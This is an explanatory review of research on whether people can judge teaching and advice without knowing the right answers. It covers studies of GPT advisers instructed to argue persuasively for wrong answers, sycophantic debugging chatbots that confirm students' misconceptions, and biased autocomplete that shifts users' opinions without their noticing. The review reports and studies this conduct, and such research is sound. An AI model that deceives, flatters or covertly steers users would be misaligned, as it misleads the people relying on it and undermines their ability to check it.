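Whether learners who judge by ease are usually right depends on how the lessons vary. If the variance of clarity is four times that of useful effort, the correlation is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6, and these learners will usually be right. If the variances are equal, the correlation is zero. If the variance of useful effort is four times that of clarity, the correlation is −0.6, and they will usually prefer the worse lesson.

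The physics experiment kept the content the same and mainly varied how much effort students had to make. Ease should mislead students most under these conditions. The experiment shows that students can rate worse teaching higher, but not how often they do so in ordinary teaching, where some lessons are hard to follow because they are bad.

### Student evaluations of teaching

Universities ask students to rate their teachers partly because they believe students learn more from highly rated ones. The main evidence comes from multisection studies, in which different instructors teach sections of the same course and all the students take the same exam. Researchers then check whether sections with higher average ratings also have higher average exam scores. In an influential review, Cohen (1981) put the correlation at about 0.43, which would mean that ratings account for about 18 percent of the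 variation in average scores between sections.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez reanalysed this evidence in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017) and concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. According to Campus Morning Mail's *It's the learning not the liking that matters*, they found little or no correlation in large studies and attributed the earlier result to small samples and publication bias.

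Small samples and publication bias can easily produce an apparent link. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in a study of ten sections, but only about 0.20 in a study of 100. If journals mostly publish significant positive results, the published small studies will show large correlations even when the true one is close to zero.

An end-of-course exam may also come too early to show what students have learned, as the five-minute test did for Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by following students into later courses. They used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to instructors in required courses. They estimated how much each introductory calculus instructor improved students' results in that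 course and in later required courses that build on it, such as engineering.

Highly rated instructors tended to have students who did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Instructors' rank in the ratings correlated with their rank for student results at 0.36 in calculus and −0.31 in the later courses. One instructor ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results, but last for results in later courses.

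Students of less experienced instructors also did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Carrell and West speculate that these instructors may have taught more closely to the exam, which all instructors saw in advance, while experienced ones taught more broadly. If so, students' ratings reflected real success on the exam that did not carry over to later courses.

This study's results warrant caution because the differences between instructors were small. An instructor one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect on later courses was similar. An individual student probably couldn't notice a difference this small.

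The apparent trade-off between performance in calculus and in later courses is also uncertain. Instructors' ranks on the two outcomes had a correlation of −0.68, but the variances and covariance in Carrell and West's model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West described ratings as poor predictors of later achievement, which is a weaker claim than that higher ratings predict lower achievement.

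However, a similar study at Bocconi University in Italy, *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011), also found a negative correlation between teachers' ratings and their effects on students' results in later courses. The differences in teaching were not trivial, since the later results of the best and worst teachers' students differed by about 43 percent of a standard deviation. Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate how good the course was for them at the time, including how pleasant it was. They support this with the finding that ratings also responded to the weather.

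### The limits of desirable difficulties

Ease is often a good sign of learning. The related word pairs in Rhodes and Castel's experiment both seemed and were easier to remember. Students who can't follow an explanation will usually learn little from it, so a complaint that a lecture made no sense deserves attention. Even some critics of student evaluations accept them as feedback for teachers and as a way to flag bad teaching.

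Making material harder does not reliably help either. The halting lecturer in Carpenter's experiment lowered people's confidence without improving their recall, so a learner who trusted whatever felt difficult would have gained nothing. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* notes that making material harder to perceive improves memory only under limited conditions. The article's second part expresses doubt that the effects of perceptual fluency in the laboratory do much harm to ordinary study, and Improve with Metacognition recommends research on more realistic differences, such as how clearly an instructor speaks.

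Mixing examples doesn't always help, either. Kornell and Bjork cite two experiments from the 1950s in which people learned categories of simple figures better in blocks. One possible reason is that blocks help people notice what members of a category have in common, while mixing helps them notice how categories differ. If so, mixing would be most useful when the categories are easy to confuse, as the landscape painters were.

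Self-testing probably helps only if learners can recall some of the material at first. Roediger and Karpicke's students recalled about 70 percent of the passage on their first attempt. Someone who remembers almost nothing and gets no corrections has much less to practise. Difficulty seems to help when it makes learners practise what they will later need to do, and when they can manage at least some of it.

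### Making ratings more informative

Ratings should be more informative after learners have tried to use what they learned. Carpenter et al. identify practice test performance as a reliable cue to how much a student knows, unlike fluency. Failing to solve a problem gives a learner evidence that a smooth lecture could not provide. But a test result helps people judge a method only if they know which method produced it, and Kornell and Bjork's students mostly did not.

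How well ratings reflect learning also depends on when students are tested and on what. The calculus students' ratings gave some information about their results in calculus but were misleading about their results in later courses. A university would have to look at those later results to learn whether the effects of teaching last, since students can't report them at the end of term.

In the Harvard experiment, students who knew more physics beforehand were better at judging how much they had learned, although the evidence for this was weaker than for the main result. Novices need guidance most, so the people who depend most on a teacher may also give the least informative ratings.

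Learners can be taught, at least to some extent, to give less weight to how easy a lesson feels. In another physics course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start of the semester, explaining that fluent teaching can create a false sense of learning. At the end of the semester, 75 percent of students said the talk had made them feel more favourable towards active learning. However, there was no comparison group, and the survey measured students' attitudes, not whether they had become better at judging what they had learned.

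Collecting more ratings reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose students' moods and tastes move their ratings up or down by about one point, and everyone gives a smooth lecturer an extra half point. In the average of 100 ratings, the individual variation shrinks to about a tenth of a point, but the extra half point remains.

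## Can people tell a good adviser from a bad one without seeing the right answers?

A person taking advice has to judge someone else's knowledge as well as their own. They can count the adviser's mistakes if they later learn the right answers, but otherwise they have to rely on other signs. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, first with human or simulated advisers and more recently with AI assistants.

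### Measuring reliance on advice

Most of these experiments use the judge-advisor system, in which the participant, or judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. Any change between the judge's two answers shows the influence of the advice.

For numerical answers, researchers often express this influence as a weight:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

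Suppose a judge guesses that something happened in 1800, the adviser says 1780, and the judge settles on 1795. The judge has given the advice a weight of (1795 − 1800) / (1780 − 1800) = 0.25. Ignoring the advice would be a weight of 0, and adopting it completely would be a weight of 1. When there are only two possible answers, researchers count how often judges switch to the adviser's answer, or measure how far judges' confidence moves towards it.

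People usually give advice too little weight, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called egocentric discounting. Averaging their own estimate with the adviser's tends to work best, but according to *Seeking advice*, people combine the two only some of the time. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found less discounting when the task was difficult, which made people less confident, and when the advice came from an expert. People therefore seem to rely on advice most when they are least able to check it.

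### Learning an adviser's quality

Participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's study guessed the dates of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution in 1787, and received an adviser's best guess and a range. They could tell better advisers from worse ones even when nobody told them the right dates. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of advisers quickly and that advisers easily lose a good reputation.

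Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, list three clues that Yaniv and Kleinberger thought people might have used. A range as wide as 1100 to 2020 suggests the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 is obviously wrong to anyone who knows roughly when the United States began. A guess of 1778 may fit something the judge half remembers. The last two clues help only a judge who already knows something about the subject.

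Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, removed most such clues. Their 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70 percent of the time. Two simulated advisers were right on 80 percent of trials and two on 60 percent. One adviser in each pair was also well calibrated, saying "I'm sure" only when right. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

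In both groups, accurate advisers and well-calibrated ones had more influence on people's final answers. Participants also rated these advisers as more competent overall, although the differences were not quite statistically significant in the group without feedback. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from feedback. But it did show that people can learn something about an adviser without seeing the right answers.

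### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people check the advice against their own answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time on 62 percent of questions, and with one who is right 60 percent of the time on 54 percent. The better adviser agrees more often, so it makes sense to use agreement as a sign of accuracy. But it is a weak sign, because a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

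If a judge's own accuracy is a, each extra percentage point of adviser accuracy changes the rate at which they agree by 2a − 1 percentage points. For a judge who is guessing, a is 0.5 and the change is zero, so the judge can't use agreement to tell a good adviser from a bad one. A judge who is wrong more often than right will agree more with the worse adviser.

Judges can learn more about an adviser by taking their own confidence into account. Someone who is 95 percent sure of an answer has good reason to think that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, while someone who is 55 percent sure has almost none. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

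Judging an adviser by agreement fails when the judge and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately, so some advisers were often wrong but usually made the same mistakes as the participant. People's ratings depended mainly on accuracy when they received feedback. Without feedback, ratings depended on agreement, and accuracy made no detectable difference. The more accurate advisers still had slightly more influence on people's final answers, a difference that the ratings did not show.

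In a third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but one agreed more when participants were already confident. People without feedback rated this adviser highest, although its lead over one of the others could have been due to chance. People with feedback rated it lowest, probably because it gave them the least new information.

Shared mistakes are likely in the canning example. Someone who believes that enough boiling kills any germ will agree with an assistant that recommends boiling water, and may distrust one that says a pressure canner is necessary. Agreement is even less informative if the assistant is sycophantic, because its answers then depend on what the user thinks.

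Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested whether agreement also affects which adviser people choose. In their experiments on historical dates, participants first received advice from two simulated advisers in turn, then chose between them on each question.

| Choice | Chose the first without feedback (%) | Chose the first with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
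| More accurate or less accurate adviser | 45 | 67 |
| More agreeing or less agreeing adviser | 63 | 52 |
| Accurate or agreeing adviser | 49 | 83 |

Without feedback, people preferred an agreeing adviser to a disagreeing one but showed no consistent preference for accuracy. When they had to choose between accuracy and agreement, the average was 49 percent, but people differed widely, with some always choosing the accurate adviser and others always choosing the agreeing one. With feedback, most people chose accuracy.

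In a version with dots and no feedback, people did choose the more accurate adviser slightly more often, 57 percent of the time. They had seen 60 answers from each adviser instead of 15. Because they were also better at the task themselves, the two advisers' rates of agreement with them differed by about 8 points instead of 4, as the formula predicts.

### Longer and more confident advice

People may also judge advice by how much of it there is. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) ran a series of studies in which 8,693 people played a game after receiving advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from others, but people thought it had helped them more, even though they didn't know how well their advisers had played. The best players had given more advice, and people apparently took the greater quantity as a sign of quality.

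This mistake is hard to correct from experience, because a player who has followed one person's advice can't see how they would have done with another's. Length is also a poor guide to the quality of an AI assistant's advice, since an assistant can produce a long answer as easily as a short one.

People also tend to assume that confident advisers are accurate, although *Trust is a two way street* describes the relationship between confidence and accuracy as weak to non-existent. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants did learn to prefer advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy, but they had a hundred answers from each adviser to learn from.

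### AI advisers with perfect and terrible records

Jones and colleagues tested whether people could learn how good an AI adviser was by talking with it. They ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

1. The participant answers 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rates their confidence in each answer. One question asks which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth reduced to the same size.
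2. The participant discusses one of these questions with an adviser for up to five minutes, then answers it again. The adviser argues for whichever answer the researchers have assigned to it.
3. The participant does the same for three more questions. Depending on the condition, the adviser is right about all four, two of the four, or none.
4. On a fifth question, the adviser always disagrees with the participant's first answer. The researchers record whether the participant switches.

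In the first experiment, 123 students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the right answer after each conversation. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the right answers.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched on the fifth question, with feedback (%) | Switched on the fifth question, without feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95 | 90 |
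| Half right | 80 | 88 |
| All wrong | 61 | 89 |

Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Feedback made the wrong adviser less influential, but most people still followed it after seeing it make four mistakes in a row.

These rates are high partly because participants felt very unsure about the fifth question. Someone with no confidence in their answer would switch half the time by chance, and someone certain of it would never switch. On this basis, Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent of participants would have switched anyway.

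The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser. The fifth question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned the 420 students to receive feedback or not, which ruled out the possibility that the first two experiments had attracted different kinds of people. Half the students had conversations, while the others saw only a hint, a single message that stated an answer without reasons.

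| Form of advice | Feedback, all right before (%) | Feedback, all wrong before (%) | No feedback, all right before (%) | No feedback, all wrong before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67 | 21 | 38 | 48 |
| Hint | 25 | 6 | 19 | 16 |

Again, the adviser's record mattered only when people had feedback. Without feedback, the bad adviser had a 10-point advantage, which could easily be chance. The pattern was much the same for hints as for conversations, so people may have been learning whether a source tends to be right, without needing rapport. But conversations changed 42 percent of answers overall, compared with 17 percent for hints.

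In the fourth experiment, the advisers were either GPT-5 (a later OpenAI model) or other participants. The judges were adults in the United States recruited online, and all received feedback. When the AI had a perfect record, its advice changed 90 percent of the judges' answers on the last question, compared with 55 percent when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

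One possible reason is that the human advisers often gave poor explanations. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. Judges may therefore have given them less credit for being right.

The AI was more persuasive than humans from the start. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the judge, the AI changed 83 percent of answers and humans changed 50 percent. The AI's messages were about four times as long, which may have helped if people mistake quantity for quality, but the researchers did not test this. They conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and falls when they see it make mistakes. In the third experiment, an adviser with a perfect record was more persuasive when people could see that it had been right, which suggests that feedback can also raise trust.

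### Ratings of the AI advisers

After the conversations, participants rated their adviser from 1 to 7. They said how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, and how often it had been wrong. The table shows average ratings from the first two experiments.

| Adviser's record | Would follow it, with feedback | Would follow it, without feedback | How often wrong, with feedback | How often wrong, without feedback |
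|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Half right | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| All wrong | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

People without feedback thought that the perfect adviser had made fewer mistakes than the other two, but they could not tell the adviser that was right half the time from the one that was always wrong. Their willingness to follow the three advisers did not differ significantly. Developers may therefore learn more by asking users how often an assistant was wrong than by asking whether they would rely on it.

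Even this signal was unreliable. In the third experiment, people without feedback gave similar estimates of how often the good and bad advisers had been wrong, although they rated the bad one less persuasive and more deceptive.

Feedback also did not always help people distinguish reliable advisers from unreliable ones in their ratings. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had been wrong half the time were almost as willing to follow it as people whose adviser had always been right. In the fourth, the difference was much larger, with the AI rated 4.0 when it had been wrong half the time and 5.4 when it had always been right.

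Participants also could not tell honest mistakes from deliberate deception. The model could have answered correctly, but the researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Participants in the first experiment rated how likely the always-wrong adviser was to have made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. The average ratings were nearly the same, at 5.7 and 5.9. This is understandable, since a wrong answer can look the same in either case. The distinction matters because someone who thinks an adviser is merely ignorant of physics may go on trusting it about other subjects.

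### Resisting an error but trusting the adviser

Participants without feedback often resisted wrong advice. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they changed their answer after 83 percent of disagreements with an adviser that was always right and 53 percent of disagreements with one that was always wrong. Yet on the fifth question they trusted both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Users who reject an AI assistant's bad answer may likewise think no worse of the assistant, and so have no reason to complain.

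Their resistance also depended on how confident they were. Across the four experiments, people who were 90 percent confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one from an AI, compared with about one point at 50 percent confidence. But confidence was not a dependable guide, because 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

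The design may have made it unusually hard to judge the adviser without feedback. In the first three experiments, the adviser agreed with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions, however accurate it was, so participants could not use agreement as a sign of accuracy. Outside the laboratory, someone who is usually right would disagree with an assistant that was always wrong most of the time. The results without feedback therefore apply best to people who know too little about a subject to do much better than guess.

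There are other reasons for caution. The students in the first three experiments all came from one US university, and the adults in the fourth all received feedback. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers and had little reason to think hard. Conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average, but people may use the same assistant for years. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5.

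The always-wrong adviser was much worse than a subtly degraded assistant would be. This strengthens the finding in one respect, because people who can't tell a perfect adviser from one that is always wrong are unlikely to notice a few extra mistakes under the same conditions. But the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and an assistant that makes an ordinary mistake may defend it less persuasively.

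### Disclosing an adviser's accuracy

People can also learn how good an adviser is if someone else measures its accuracy and tells them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this using transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it.

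The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, another OpenAI model. The researchers selected transcripts on which GPT-4 had been right or wrong to create advisers that were right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Only some participants learned how accurate their adviser was.

The 60-percent adviser improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew how good it was. With the 20-percent adviser, people who did not know its quality were less accurate than they had been alone, while those who knew relied on it less and avoided this drop. The 40-percent adviser made no significant difference either way.

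Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the excessive reliance to participants' expectation that the AI would be better at detecting lies than the weaker advisers actually were. If so, users may rely on an assistant just as much after it gets worse, because they still expect it to be as good as it was.

Disclosure worked here because the researchers knew the right answers and could calculate the adviser's accuracy. A published accuracy score for an assistant would be less useful if it was measured on easier questions than users ask, or before an update that made the assistant worse.

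### What feedback adds

Users who see the right answers can find mistakes that nothing in the advice hints at. They can also learn who was wrong when they and the adviser disagreed, and discover mistakes they both made. Even so, one person would need a lot of this feedback to notice a small decline in the quality of the advice.

Suppose an assistant's accuracy on two-option questions falls from 95 to 90 percent. A user who learns every right answer would need about 220 answers from before the change and 220 from after it for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. At 20 questions a week, this would take 11 weeks before the change and 11 weeks after it.

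Suppose the user never learns the right answers but is right 70 percent of the time and counts how often the assistant agrees. If the user's mistakes are independent of the assistant's, agreement falls only from 68 to 66 percent when the assistant gets worse. To detect this, the user would need about 4,400 answers from before the change and 4,400 from after, which would take more than four years to collect. Giving more weight to answers they were confident about would shorten this, but they would still learn much more slowly than someone who sees the right answers.

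Everyday feedback is rarely as good as in these experiments, where it was immediate and came from a source participants had good reason to believe. Programmers do get quick feedback on an assistant's code when it crashes. But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may arrive much later. When a job application or a business decision fails, the advice may not be to blame. Questions about history, politics or personal relationships may never have a settled answer.

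Feedback can also mislead, as when a badly canned batch of beans happens to be safe.

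## Do users notice when an AI assistant's answers are wrong or have been made worse?

Jones and colleagues' advisers only discussed quiz questions, but several research teams have built assistants with a known flaw, given people a task to do with them, and measured the harm and whether anyone noticed. Some asked people directly what they had noticed or how accurate the assistant was. Others collected only ratings, which can show that people were less satisfied but not that they had noticed the flaw.

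### Debugging with a chatbot that agrees

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to repair two programs, one of which trained a model to predict who earns a high income. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as failing to shuffle the data.

1. The student looks at the program, writes down what might be wrong with it, and rates their confidence in 12 true or false statements about it.
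2. The student spends 10 to 15 minutes improving the program with a chatbot's help.
3. The student rates the 12 statements again, then rates the chatbot and their own progress.
4. The student does the same with the other program and a different chatbot.
5. An interviewer asks what differences, if any, the student noticed between the chatbots.

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, worked out what the student seemed to misunderstand and passed this on to the chatbots. The researchers told one chatbot to support the student's belief anyway. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the mistake.

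When sample questions contained a misconception, an AI judge found the correcting chatbot more accurate 68 percent of the time and the agreeing one more accurate 23 percent of the time. There was no clear difference on questions without a misconception. The flaw was therefore subtle, because it appeared mainly when the student was already mistaken and the chatbot gave a plausible answer that confirmed the mistake.

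Students achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement in the model's predictions with the correcting chatbot, but only 5 percent with the agreeing one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought a similar number of misconceptions to each chatbot and relied on both about equally often, but they spent a much larger share of their time acting on bad advice when they used the agreeing one. One student spent several rounds fixing irrelevant code that the chatbot had supplied, and explained afterwards that "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

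Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In the interviews, 12 of the 24 said they noticed no difference. Another five noticed one but attributed it to features such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. Only seven described anything related to sycophancy, such as a chatbot that just repeated their own ideas. Bo and colleagues' headline figure, that 71 percent did not notice, combines the 12 and the five.

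The ratings were somewhat informative. Students said the correcting chatbot did more to help them consider alternative ideas, and that with it they were more engaged and the program improved more. They could check the improvement by running the program and seeing how well it scored. But some who did badly with the agreeing chatbot blamed themselves. One thought they had asked it uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because their questions were not open-ended enough.

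Good advice could also get a bad rating. One student was sure that a model with only six inputs could not be overfitting (learning its training data too closely to do well on new data). The correcting chatbot said the model was overfitting. The student ignored this and later rated the chatbot unreliable for insisting on a problem that the student still did not believe existed.

Twenty-four students from one university are too few to give precise figures. If 71 percent of them missed the sycophancy, the true rate among similar students could be anywhere from about 51 to 85 percent. Bo and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the similar ratings make a large difference in opinion unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one. The difference in performance was clear even in this sample, but it may be larger than the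 difference between two versions of an ordinary assistant, which works without the help of a second model that has the solutions.

The students used both chatbots within 90 minutes, so comparing them should have been easier than remembering how good an assistant was last month. But nobody had told them that the chatbots differed, and they used each one on a different program, so they could have attributed any difference they saw to the programs.

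### Wrong answers about food benefits

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers with an average of four years' experience from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions in their own field, about who qualifies for food stamps in California and what applicants have to report. Of the 125 caseworkers, 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question.

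The researchers prepared a right and a wrong suggestion in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent. The wrong suggestions were subtle in that they were plausible errors earlier language models had produced. One example might be that a cash gift from a relative does not count as income.

Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49 percent of the questions right. Those with the most accurate chatbots (96 to 100 percent) did 27 percentage points better, and even those with the least accurate (53 to 73 percent) did 8 points better. Wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy on individual questions. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38 percent with no suggestion, 73 percent with a right one and about 20 percent with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing. The damage was greatest on easy questions, which at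 least three-quarters of caseworkers could answer by themselves. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy on these by about two-thirds.

Gosciak and colleagues also asked the caseworkers how accurate they thought the chatbot had been. The correlation between their answers and its actual accuracy was 0.04. With 94 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.24, which is still weak. Just over half of the caseworkers had a chatbot that was at least 96 percent accurate, which left less variation to detect. Still, some had seen 21 wrong suggestions out of 45, and the caseworkers showed no clear tendency to follow a bad chatbot less often than a good one.

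The caseworkers could not tell which suggestions to follow, and they rejected good advice as well as accepting bad advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. This would explain why the caseworkers who thought most highly of their chatbot scored best, since following any of these chatbots more often tended to help.

The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, the usual ways of checking an answer. The questions were also unusually hard, and caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, although the results were similar for those who passed.

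### Suggestions with a slant

An assistant can also mislead without factual errors, by consistently favouring one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion.

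In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also found that participants' attitudes moved towards the AI assistant's position, but most participants were unaware of its bias or influence. Most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to Requarth (2026) in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

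In this study, the researchers measured awareness directly, and the flaw was very subtle. Any one suggestion might be a fair point. The slant appears only in the pattern across suggestions, so a writer who judges each one on its merits may never notice it.

The science writer Requarth argues that expertise gives little protection against this kind of influence. An expert may well notice that a particular suggestion is wrong, but noticing that an assistant has changed which questions seem worth asking is a different skill. Even an expert who rejects every suggestion can come away with a different view of the problem. Requarth cites an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it while the agents mostly denied it.

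Requarth also cites a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it. That result comes from only six people, and neither of these studies involved a modern AI assistant. He says that nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

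There is better reason to expect experts to catch factual errors. One student in Bo and colleagues' study said it was easy to spot wrong information in a field one knows well, but that they could not spot it in the experiment. But the caseworkers' experience and familiarity with the material were only weakly related to their performance. In Bo and colleagues' small sample, knowing more about machine learning did not predict who noticed the sycophancy.

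### Ratings of sycophantic assistants

People often give good ratings to an assistant that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how people respond to sycophantic advice about conflicts with others. In a 2025 version of the paper, people who had received sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the conflict, but they trusted the assistant more, thought its answers were better, and were more likely to say they would use it again. Requarth notes that participants often called such assistants "objective", "fair" or "honest". The sycophancy was strong, but the advice was polite and sympathetic, and people who believe they were right will see nothing odd in an assistant that agrees with them.

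In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, left one with its default behaviour, and told one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. They tested each version on general knowledge and on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

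| Version | Right on general knowledge (%) | Right after repeated pressure from a user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53 | 82 |
| Default | 54 | 60 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54 | 45 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54 | 9 |

A developer who tested only general knowledge would have thought the four versions equally good. So might a user who never argued with them.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default for respectfulness, satisfaction and trust. Its average trust rating was 3.7, compared with 4.3 for the default. The sycophantic versions scored about as well as the default, so people neither rewarded nor penalised extra sycophancy.

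These ratings are weak evidence about whether people can detect errors. The policy questions had no right answers, and nobody asked participants whether the assistant was too agreeable. The instructions changed both how often each version disagreed and how it expressed disagreement, so people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed. In a separate study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on two emails, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably. For a simple task like this, people may lose little by preferring the more agreeable assistant.

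*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that ratings fell when sycophancy increased. In the experiment, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 59 points.

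In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, with weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. That people noticed the flaw is only inferred from these ratings, and the flaw was not subtle. Compared with 54 other models, the ordinary chatbot was about average in sycophancy, while the other was far more sycophantic than anything on the market.

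The two sets of results are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to that point. Ratings would then fall if an update made a typical assistant extremely sycophantic, but they might rise if it made a frank assistant somewhat sycophantic. They might hardly change for changes between these two, as happened with Naveed and Fain's default and sycophantic versions. The difference may also come from the task, since a person who has quarrelled with a friend wants to hear that they were right, while someone deciding how to invest mainly wants to choose well.

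Being happy with a mildly sycophantic assistant is not always a mistake. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot made participants slightly more accurate on decisions with a right answer than people who had no chatbot. On average, it also moved people away from their initial leanings, apparently because it gave them enough useful information to outweigh its bias.

### What users go by

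Users judge an answer partly by how certain it sounds. According to Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, people pay close attention to phrases like "I'm not sure", but language models seem reluctant to use them. An answer without such a phrase seems safe even when it isn't. Steyvers and Peters expect people who know little about a subject to be most vulnerable, because such people are worse at judging how much others know about it.

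Length is another cue. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Steyvers and Peters, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even though the answers were no more accurate. This resembles the effect of large print on judgments of learning, but the cause is probably different, since large print is easier to read while a long text takes more work. Length is more likely to suggest thoroughness, as the amount of advice apparently did in Levari, Gilbert and Wilson's game. Ease of reading could still add to the effect if the extra sentences spell out every step, so that readers never have to stop and think.

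Users disagree about what a friendly tone means. Three students in Bo and colleagues' study associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with poor answers, and one said they would rather have a rude chatbot. Two others found a positive tone encouraging. A change in tone could therefore raise some users' ratings and lower others' while the average stays the same.

Experience outside the laboratory seems to teach some people to recognise sycophancy. When the interviewer asked about overly agreeable chatbots in real life, 12 of the 24 students described chatbots that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. These students were drawing on months or years of use instead of 15 minutes, so short experiments may underestimate how many users eventually notice. But the students gave these examples only after the interviewer raised the subject, and several had just failed to recognise the same behaviour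 in the experiment.

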